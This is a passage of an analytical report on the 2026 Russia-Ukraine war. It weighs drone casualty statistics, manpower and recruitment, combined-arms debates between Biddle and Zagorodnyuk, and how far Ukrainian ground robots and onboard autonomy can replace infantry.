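The Ukrainian Defence Ministry publishes a count of Russian losses from drone strikes, which ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) breaks down by month. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) gives the separate tally of the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch. Mandle cites a much lower number for vehicles.

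| Source and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| RUSI, February 2025 | 60–70% | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, by all tactical drones |
| Mandle, 2025 | 10–15% | Vehicles destroyed, by FPV drones only |
| Zagorodnyuk, April 2026 | Over 80% | Russian casualties, by drone units |
| Fedorov, in Thomas, September 2026 | Over 95% | Strikes on the battlefield |
| ArmyInform, October 2026 | 302,000 from 1 January to 25 October | Russian soldiers hit by drones, on verified video |
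| Militarnyi, 30 November 2026 | 20,002 in November | Russian soldiers hit by the Unmanned Systems Forces alone |

The two figures for equipment conflict less than they seem to, because they depend partly on which weapon gets credit for a loss. A tank may hit a mine and stop, and an FPV drone may burn it an hour later. Mandle reports that most FPV strikes on armour follow this pattern.

Ukraine's General Staff also estimates Russian losses from every cause. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* gives 449,404 killed and wounded from January to November 2026, with 54,400 of them in October. Subtracting the last two months leaves 326,900 for January to September. The ministry's videos show drones hitting 273,911 soldiers in those nine months, or 84 percent of that total. In October the share fell to about 63 percent, because total daily losses rose by nearly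 half while daily drone hits rose by only about a tenth. Perhaps other weapons killed more Russians that month, or perhaps the General Staff's estimate became less consistent with the video count.

An outside estimate makes the official counts harder to reconcile. According to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) put all Russian casualties at over 30,000 a month in 2026. The ministry counted an average of about 30,200 drone hits a month from January to June. Unless drones caused nearly every casualty, one of those numbers is wrong. The videos may show some men twice, or men who were barely hurt.

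Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment, so drone crews have a reason to film their strikes, while gunners firing at a distant treeline rarely get such footage. A drone maker's figure deserves less trust than any of these, since the company is selling the weapon. It is still reasonable to believe that drones caused well over half of Russia's casualties in 2026.

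Even if the true share were 84 percent, an army might still need the weapons responsible for the rest. Artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, when armies were the largest their countries had ever raised. The share also depends on which weapons an army has. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) reports that senior officers in Ukrainian drone regiments said they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they lacked alternatives.

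The weapons also depend on one another. Watling found that most FPV kills happen within three kilometres of Ukraine's forward fighting positions. Infantry in those positions force attackers to stop or come into the open, and keep them away from the drone pilots. Howitzers keep working in rain and heavy jamming, and can collapse a dugout that an FPV drone would barely damage.

### The kill zone and the men who cross it

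The kill zone is the strip on both sides of the front where drones can find and hit most things that move. In June 2026, ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* put its depth at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line. Neither army could mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of it, and neither had managed a large manoeuvre since late 2023.

Commanders split platoons into groups of a few men and spread them out because a platoon in one trench is an easy target. Drone crews watch the gaps between positions when the weather allows. Trucks bringing food and ammunition are easier to hit than dug-in soldiers, so soldiers often walk the last kilometres to their positions and stay for weeks, while drones and ground robots carry many of their supplies. Each extra soldier at the front adds to the supplies that must cross open ground.

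Ogarkov expected long-range weapons to have roughly this effect on concentrations of troops. Baluyevsky and Pukhov likewise argued in 2025 that troops can no longer gather unseen and that armies will have to fight for superiority in drones. Russian planners seem more conservative. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* concludes that Russia cannot meet all its needs with tactical precision weapons and will combine them with traditional artillery.

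The Russian army has adapted its ground operations, although Slipchenko expected such operations to gradually disappear. Watling describes soldiers infiltrating in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat. Each man hangs a radio around his neck and a torch between his legs so that he can see his feet. A command post tracks the group by drone and directs it to a hiding place near the Ukrainian line. The men carry several days' supplies, and drones may bring them more.

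These groups test how strongly Ukraine holds a position and gradually build up a force that can cut it off. They also draw out Ukrainian drones, which helps the Russians locate the pilots. Once enough men are in place and fog or other bad weather has grounded many drones, larger groups ride forward on motorcycles and buggies, sometimes with armoured vehicles, along the boundaries between Ukrainian units. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023. Russia later brought more tanks back, mostly for deliberate attacks.

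Russia also copied Ukraine's drone tactics. It announced a separate drone branch in December 2024 and had set it up by late 2025. *Rethinking Ukraine's Manpower Challenge* (Kevliuk, Favorska and Zagorodnyuk, 2026) reports that Russia's Rubikon programme systematically attacks supply routes and command posts well behind the front. Other strikes target Ukrainian drone pilots. As the pilots move back, their drones can't reach as far beyond the Ukrainian line, and the infantry ahead of them loses some of its protection.

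Infiltration works best where defenders are too few. Watling blames Ukrainian recruitment shortfalls for weakening the defences enough to allow it. The Atlantic Council's *Russia's advance on Pokrovsk exposes Ukraine's growing manpower crisis* quotes President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying, in autumn 2025, that Russians outnumbered Ukrainians at Pokrovsk by eight to one. Drones can rush to a threatened sector, but UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine adapts as the war pushes both armies toward their limits* compares them to "fire brigades" that cannot replace infantry along a thousand-kilometre front. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state outlet with a strong incentive to promote the country's drones, which makes its account of their limits more credible.

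### Losses, recruits and the size of the armies

The Russian army grew much larger while drones were spreading. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with fewer than 200,000 troops. *The composition of Russian forces in Ukraine* (Kluge, 2026) uses federal budget payments to calculate that about 550,000 contract soldiers and fewer than 170,000 mobilized men were fighting there by August 2026.

Russia is finding it harder to maintain the size of its army. Kluge's *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026) estimates that 327,000 men signed contracts between January and November 2026, 12 percent fewer than a year earlier. About 30,200 signed in November. The average regional signing bonus rose 31 percent in a year, to 1.68 million rubles (about $20,000).

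Estimates of Russian losses vary:

- CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* counted 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including as many as 450,000 dead.
- Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 30, 2026* (2026) puts the total at about 1,656,000.
- Leaked Russian government statistics put the dead alone above 490,000, as Cole (2026), in *Putin struggles to replenish huge troop losses*, reports.

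Kyiv's figure for Russian casualties in November is more than twice that month's recruitment. Many of the wounded return to fight, so the Russian army didn't necessarily shrink by 38,000 men. CSIS thought casualties had probably exceeded recruitment since the start of 2026, but Kluge found in August that the number of contract soldiers in Ukraine had risen. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, much of Russia's wartime expansion is likely to last and to leave the country with a larger army that depends more on mobilization, which is nearly the opposite of what Slipchenko wanted.

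Ukraine's army is also large and short of men. In January 2025 Zelenskyy put its strength at 880,000, and that year he said roughly 25,000 to 27,000 people were being mobilized a month. In January 2026 Fedorov told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave, so the army has fewer soldiers available than its official strength. SCEEUS's *The Ukrainian Mobilization Challenge* describes the shortage as severe by late 2025. CSIS estimated that Ukraine had suffered 525,000 to 625,000 casualties by June 2026, and The Debrief reports that 125,000 to 150,000 of these were deaths.

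The trend may have improved since then. Mykhailo Drapatyi, who became commander-in-chief in July 2026, said on 6 December that Ukraine's monthly losses had fallen by 25 percent in four months, even though it was attacking on two fronts. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*, notes that Kyiv publishes no loss figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Drones may explain part of the fall, as may Drapatyi's reluctance to sacrifice men for every position.

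Kevliuk and colleagues argue that Ukraine still has enough people of military age and that the problem is how the army uses them. Exhaustion, poor commanders and uncertainty about when they can leave drive soldiers away, while the 3rd Assault Brigade attracts several hundred volunteers a month. Near Kupyansk in late 2025, Ukraine used drones and artillery to reverse a Russian advance with relatively few soldiers at the point of contact. This is good evidence that drones can reduce the infantry needed in a particular operation, but much weaker evidence about how many people the whole army needs. The same article calls infantry "indispensable".

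### Why a thin front can need a large army

A simple formula separates the number of soldiers in contact from the size of the army:

**soldiers needed = (soldiers on the line × rotation) + support + replacements**

"Rotation" is the number of soldiers the army needs for each one at the front, because others are resting, training or travelling. "Support" covers everyone who works behind the line, including drone crews. "Replacements" are the recruits already in training to make up for expected losses. The numbers below are invented and assume a front of 1,000 kilometres.

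| | Densely held front | Thinly held front |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on the line | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Rotation | × 2 | × 3 |
| Line and rotation together | 200,000 | 120,000 |
| Support | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| Replacements (10,000 losses a month × 4 months' training) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **490,000** | **480,000** |

In the example, the number of soldiers on the line falls by 60 percent, but the army shrinks by only 2 percent. It needs more soldiers for rotation because weeks in an isolated dugout exhaust people and getting in and out is slow. It also needs more support because drones require pilots, technicians, drivers and people to protect them all. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force.

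The saving would be larger under different assumptions. If support stayed at 250,000 and rotation at two, the thin front would need 370,000 soldiers, about a quarter fewer than the dense one. Halving losses would save another 20,000. Drones could therefore shrink an army, but only if they reduced the work behind the front as well as the number of people at it. If losses rose instead, the saving could disappear. Ukraine's army has also often skimped on rotation for lack of troops, leaving soldiers at the front too long.

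### What infantry, artillery and reserves still do

Watling studied some of Ukraine's most successful assault units, which take a sector in about five to ten days. They first use drones and electronic intelligence to find the enemy's guns, pilots and supply routes. Then they cut the sector off by using drones to mine the roads and laser-guided artillery shells to destroy hardened targets that small drones cannot reliably break. Drones then attack the fighting positions for another day or two.

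When conditions are right for an assault, FPV drones hover over the defenders to stop them moving, and support weapons, ideally on ground robots, keep them under fire. Jamming protects the attackers from enemy drones but also disrupts their own, so unguided artillery is especially useful then. Tanks and armoured carriers bring the infantry forward. Modified armoured vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. The infantry then clears each position with grenades.

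After that, the assault troops withdraw and fresh infantry digs new positions, because the enemy knows where the old ones are. An army needs reserves to do this. Most Ukrainian brigades spend so long on the line that they struggle to rotate, leaving little chance to train newcomers or prepare an attack.

Ukrainian officers told Watling that units lose about 5 percent of their force in successful attacks of this kind in good terrain, and 10 percent in bad terrain. Units lose up to 50 percent in failed assaults without these methods. The figures come from two commanders, and comparing successes with failures exaggerates the difference, but a smaller gap would still matter. Watling also warns NATO against copying the average Ukrainian brigade, which relies on drones partly because it is short of other resources.

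### Evolution or revolution?

Much of this resembles what Stephen Biddle described in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that armies learned in 1917 and 1918 to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and concealment, suppressing the enemy while they moved, and combining infantry with artillery and tanks. Defenders deployed in depth and kept reserves. Biddle called this the "modern system". It is hard to carry out, and better weapons harm armies that use it badly far more than those that use it well.

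Biddle applied the argument to the 1991 Gulf War before he wrote the book. Fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers was killed, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's against Poland or France in 1939–40. Slipchenko took this result as evidence of a new kind of war, but Biddle thought that advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi crews piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and gave no protection from shells, and many units posted no guards to warn of an attack. Biddle thought the same weapons would have achieved much less against a competent army.

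In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Biddle used loss rates to argue that the war in Ukraine showed gradual change in warfare. He estimated that Russia had lost between half and nearly all of its prewar tank fleet in about a year and a half. But Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. He also estimated that Ukrainian artillery caused about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with two or three in the world wars, which is a real increase but one that took a century.

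Biddle's comparisons are useful, but he published them in the summer of 2023, before FPV drones arrived by the million and Russian tanks largely left the front. Tank losses can now fall because commanders keep tanks hidden, so a low loss rate no longer shows that tanks can survive an attack. Mandle reached a similar conclusion, but expected a peace on terms that favoured Russia in 2025. CSIS found that Russia had lost the initiative by mid-2026, with a net loss of about 400 square kilometres of territory in April and May.

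Zagorodnyuk uses a different test for a revolution in military affairs, which is whether established ways of fighting have stopped producing the results commanders expect. He believes they now have. Ukraine reportedly made 4 million drones in 2025, so it can use precision weapons on a large scale, and its battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from drones, sensors and soldiers into one picture. Units modify their drones in days or weeks. Controlling the air at high altitude no longer protects the troops below from small drones, which undermines the Western habit of winning air superiority before manoeuvring.

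Zagorodnyuk accepts that Ukraine still needs armour and artillery but calls this objection "beside the point". He also says fully autonomous weapons are immature. The revolution he describes relies on large numbers of weapons, unlike the American version of the 1990s, and an army could go through it and still need many soldiers.

Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree most clearly over whether skilled troops using combined arms can still break through. The best test would be attacks by well-trained infantry, with plenty of artillery, armour and jamming, on a defence as thick with drones as Ukraine's. Biddle's case would be much stronger if such attacks repeatedly broke through and kept advancing, at losses similar to those of earlier wars, while Zagorodnyuk's would be much stronger if they repeatedly stalled in the kill zone.

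The assault units Watling describes provide limited early evidence, and it is mixed. Their low losses suggest that skill still matters as much as Biddle thinks. But they take one sector at a time and then have to dig in, and ISW had seen no operational breakthrough by June 2026. Russia has had the equipment for a better test but has wasted its infantry, and Ukraine has had too few of the right units.

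## Can ground robots and onboard AI do what infantry do?

Ukraine's strongest reason for trying to replace infantry with machines is that it has too few infantry. Most of its ground robots, which a person usually steers remotely, carry supplies or wounded soldiers. A small number carry weapons, and some Ukrainians expect those to take over much of the fighting.

### The Ukrainian case for substitution

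Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces until February 2024, wrote in *The Economist* in November 2023 that the two armies were too evenly matched in technology for either to break through. He wanted new ways to fight in the air, jam signals, hit enemy artillery and cross minefields. In an essay for CNN three months later, he argued that Russia could mobilize people more easily than Ukraine, whose institutions were avoiding unpopular measures, and he made cheap unmanned systems the first priority. But he had also asked for more trained reserves in 2023, so he evidently still expected to need soldiers. His later writing on battlefield trends caused another stir in Kyiv, Milanović reported in *Zalužni opet piše i komentariše*.

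Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January 2026 until Zelenskyy dismissed him in July, launched the private "Army of Robots" project on 26 September. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* quotes the project's website: "The answer is not more people on the front lines, but full autonomy". Fedorov has also started an investment fund and a company, so he may profit if governments agree with him.

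YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) gives Fedorov's two main targets as putting a humanoid robot in combat within six months and taking a Russian position without infantry within a year. The humanoids would start with much simpler tasks, which are reloading machine guns, changing the batteries in sensors and launching drones. These are some of the chores that still require a person beside an unmanned weapon.

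Such robots cost $40,000–$70,000 each, and Fedorov wants to cut that to $10,000–$20,000, according to InternetUA's *Прототип робота для війни буде готовий впродовж місяця* (2026). He thinks the army may need tens of thousands. At today's prices, 30,000 would cost $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion, and at his target prices $300 million to $600 million.

On 30 September Fedorov said that the first prototype should be ready in about a month. It does not appear to have been shown publicly in that time. His two main deadlines, in late March and late September 2027, have not yet passed.

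### Carrying, evacuating and clearing mines

In Ukraine, robots have already taken over a lot of the hauling. InternetUA reported in September that the defence ministry recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) puts the year's total above 100,000 by 20 August, or roughly one mission every three and a half minutes. None of these were combat missions, according to the ministry's wording in Компьютерное Обозрение's *НРК виконали понад 100 000 завдань з початку року* (2026).

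The ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots by July, according to 24 Канал's *Более 16 600 миссий за июнь*. In early November 24 Канал reported a new monthly record of more than 31,000 missions, though that count may include fire support. Units earn points towards equipment for robot deliveries and evacuations, so they have a reason to log every trip. Better record-keeping might explain some of the growth, but probably not a fourfold increase.

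Soldiers move supplies from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or small all-terrain vehicles, and finally to their own backs. Robots are most useful on that last stretch.

In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. Bidochko reports that the brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. The brigade says robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead from the battlefield. Khartiia, another Ukrainian formation known for its robots, also uses them mainly for logistics.

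Evacuation by robot is slow and uncomfortable, and nobody can treat the patient on the way. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders sent a robot to fetch a casualty 12 kilometres away because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot, and operators lost contact with it for a time, but the soldier survived.

Another Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His rescuers lost six robots trying to reach him before a seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of success, an army would lose an average of six robots per rescue, worth $120,000 at an assumed price of $20,000 each. Four-man rescue teams facing the same odds would lose 24 people for each one saved. No sensible commander would keep sending them, but using robots made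 it possible to keep trying. The real odds may be worse, since armies seldom publicize failed rescues.

Mine clearing suits robots for the same reason. If a robot sets off a mine by accident, the army loses a machine, but the mine is gone. Robots cleared mines before soldiers drove through in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near Lyman in the Donetsk region that Ukraine's Third Army Corps finished in October 2026.

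### Assaults without soldiers

Khartiia carried out what Bidochko calls Ukraine's first fully robotized operation near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan (2026) says it involved dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. Human operators controlled the robots, which watched the Russian positions, cleared mines and fired machine guns. Ryan does not list staying there afterwards among the robots' jobs.

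Later attacks were more varied. In May 2026 the 100th Mechanized Brigade attacked a Russian shelter with three robots, one of which distracted the defenders while another delivered the explosives. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, and the robot fired on targets there. Ukrainian commandos had raided the spit in August 2024 and withdrawn. Robots are promising for raids because a raid doesn't require anyone to hold the ground.

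Zelenskyy made a bigger claim in April 2026, announcing that unmanned platforms alone had taken a Russian position for the first time in the war and that the Russians in it had surrendered. He did not say who occupied the position afterwards. Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, set a similar feat as a target for 2027, so the army probably did not yet know how to repeat it reliably.

The largest known attempt to assault positions with ground robots was reported on 6 November 2026. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays claims on Russian Telegram channels that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 robots against Russian positions. Two reportedly carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried anti-tank weapons, and eight were meant to blow themselves up.

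The same channels say that Russian reconnaissance spotted the group and that drones stopped it, but according to 24 Канал, they also called the attack an alarm bell. Russian sources have an interest in reporting a success, but the Ukrainian coverage doesn't claim that the robots took the position. 24 Канал counts the attack as a different kind of victory because no Ukrainian infantry took part, so none died.

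Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russia's drones won but thinks the next 28 robots might get through. That is possible, especially if Ukraine first deals with the Russian drone crews. By the Russian account, machines did the fighting on both sides and Russian soldiers held their trenches. For now, the attack is evidence that an army can attack without infantry, but only weak evidence that it can win that way.

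### Vivaldi and the 6,000 missing infantrymen

Operation Vivaldi is better evidence because Ukraine did gain ground. For months beforehand, Ukrainian aircraft struck targets behind the Russian front. Heavy bomber drones also dropped ground robots carrying explosives behind Russian lines, which RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* calls a world first.

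The corps claimed 277 square kilometres of ground, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, but Axe's *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (2026) gives about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometres. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the result was a local operational success that had not decisively changed the war.

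24 Канал reported in October that robots had replaced about 6,000 infantrymen in the operation, performing up to 80 percent of logistics tasks and more than 90 percent of evacuations. It did not explain how the 6,000 was counted, so the figure could mean 6,000 fewer soldiers in the corps or 6,000 dangerous trips avoided. The percentages suggest that robots mostly replaced porters and stretcher-bearers. In Ukraine, infantrymen often do these jobs, so the robots may have freed some of them to fight or rest.

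Axe (2026) writes in *Armored assaults aren't dead* that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry still had to ride in on armoured trucks to take and hold the ground. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) also describes robots clearing the way for infantry. Ryan sees the operation as the start of "robotic ground combat", by which he means large numbers of robots working with people and traditional weapons.

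### Holding, searching and taking prisoners

Infantry holding a position watch the approaches at all hours, stop intruders, repair the dugout after shelling and deal with anyone who turns up, including lost comrades and civilians. An armed robot can watch and shoot for a while. Around the end of 2025, the Third Army Corps reported that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for about 45 days, with servicing and fresh ammunition every two days. This is the best example so far of a robot holding ground, but it involves one robot at one position and was reported by the robot's own side.

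In February 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) described a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines. But in October, holding positions was still among the jobs Fedorov wanted robots to do, according to *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026). In November, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Musiienko also described holding positions as something robots might do later.

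The accounts may be using "hold" in different senses. Drones and a few armed robots can make a gap between two trenches too dangerous to cross, which is often the most a thinly manned defence can achieve. They are less useful once two or three Russians have slipped into a cellar in the fog, because somebody then has to go in and get them out.

Stairs, closed doors and rubble can obstruct ground robots inside buildings, and radio signals fade below ground. In November 2026 EconoTimes, citing The Kyiv Independent, reported that Ukrainian scouts still search buildings, sometimes spending hours under cover in pairs while Russian drones look for them. The scouts now also counter infiltrators. Small drones can make searches safer by checking through windows and along corridors first, but they can miss someone hidden under the floor.

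Robots have had a little more success taking prisoners. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers in Kharkiv region had surrendered after its drones and ground robots attacked their position, and that drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines. It worked because the Russians wanted to give up. A robot cannot search a prisoner for a hidden grenade or bandage a wound, and people were waiting at the Ukrainian lines to take the men into custody.

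### Jamming, cables and autonomy

Most of these machines depend on a link to an operator. Electronic warfare can jam the control signal or the returning video with noise, and it can also make satellite navigation give false positions. Ground robots lose their link more easily than aerial drones because hills, trees and buildings block the signal even without jamming. Engineers have tried several remedies, all with drawbacks.

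| How the machine gets its instructions | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Cheap and simple | Jamming and terrain can cut the link |
| Satellite | Operators can be far away | The army depends on whoever runs the network |
| Fibre-optic cable | Radio jamming has no effect | The spool is heavy, and the cable can snag or break |
| Onboard software | The machine can continue after losing contact | It needs computing power and good data, and its mistakes are harder to stop |

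Cables have spread quickly because they solve the jamming problem without requiring the machine to interpret its surroundings. In September 2026 the defence ministry said it had approved 650 more types of drone, of which 231 were fibre-optic, The Jerusalem Post reported. Reuters found that many of the drones and other unmanned systems in Vivaldi were controlled by satellite through Starshield, the military counterpart of the American Starlink network. A Ukrainian robot assault may therefore depend on an American company's decisions.

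Onboard autonomy would be the most important change, but it is also the remedy whose advertised abilities most exceed its actual use. RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published on 26 November 2026, draws on conversations with Ukrainian technicians and users. They described AI that does narrow jobs, such as recognizing and following an object in a video or helping a drone navigate without satellite signals, but software rarely handles a whole engagement.

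One example is Sky Sentinel, a gun turret designed to shoot down Russian drones by itself. Its users told RUSI that the autonomous mode was immature and largely ineffective because there was too little good training data, so people almost always operate the turret by remote control. Russia also keeps changing its drones, so older data becomes less useful. Yet shooting down drones is a fairly simple task for a machine, because there are few civilians in the sky and drones do not surrender.

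A Straits Times columnist wrote in *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) that "Hornet" drones had struck targets around Mariupol in June without human intervention. But Ondřej Rosendorf, a security researcher at the University of Hamburg, says in Respekt's *Robotičtí terminátoři na Ukrajině neválčí, poslední rozhodnutí pořád dělá člověk* that a person still makes the last decision.

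Part of this disagreement may be about where the decision takes place. If a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch, an advertiser can call the drone autonomous and a researcher can say a human decided. The RUSI account deserves more weight than the column because it is based on what users say they do with the equipment.

On 25 August the state purchasing agency opened its first tender for ground robots built to the defence ministry's own specifications, covering both supply and attack models. The army was buying machines for people to steer, since the robots must support remote control and send live video to an operator, InternetUA reported.

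This could change fairly fast. Zelenskyy's warning in October that AI might sharply reduce the human role in battle led RBC-Ukraine to ask experts whether war without people was a year away. Ukraine has a lot of combat video, and money and organization can reduce the main obstacles RUSI found, which are scattered data and poorly connected systems. Better software would help robots reach a trench despite jamming long before it helped them tell who in a dark cellar is a soldier.

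### The people behind the robots

Every robot mission needs an operator and usually several other people. Someone drives the robot to its starting point, someone loads it, and technicians repair it, charge its batteries and keep its communications link working. A drone crew often watches the route. At the destination, someone unloads the supplies or lifts a casualty aboard. The missions also depend on instructors, warehouse staff and the factory workers who build replacements for lost robots.

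The 3rd Assault Brigade's 300 tons a month is about 10 tons a day. Moving that would take 400 trips by soldiers carrying 25 kilograms each, or 50 trips by robots carrying 200 kilograms each. If each soldier made one trip a day and each robot trip occupied four people for a day, using robots would cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200. This is a rough estimate, since everything except the tonnage is assumed and the brigade never moved all of it on foot. If each robot trip occupied eight people, robots would not reduce the number of people needed, but far fewer would have to cross open ground.

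Operators are safer than the infantry they support, but many are still within reach of Russian weapons. The operator of a robotic machine gun works from a protected position, sometimes a dugout only hundreds of metres away, according to a photo caption in *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026). That is deep inside the kill zone. Robot crews are as tempting a target for Russian units as drone pilots, since losing a trained operator hurts Ukraine more than losing a robot. Satellite links let some operators work much farther back, but the machines still need people nearby to load, launch and repair them.
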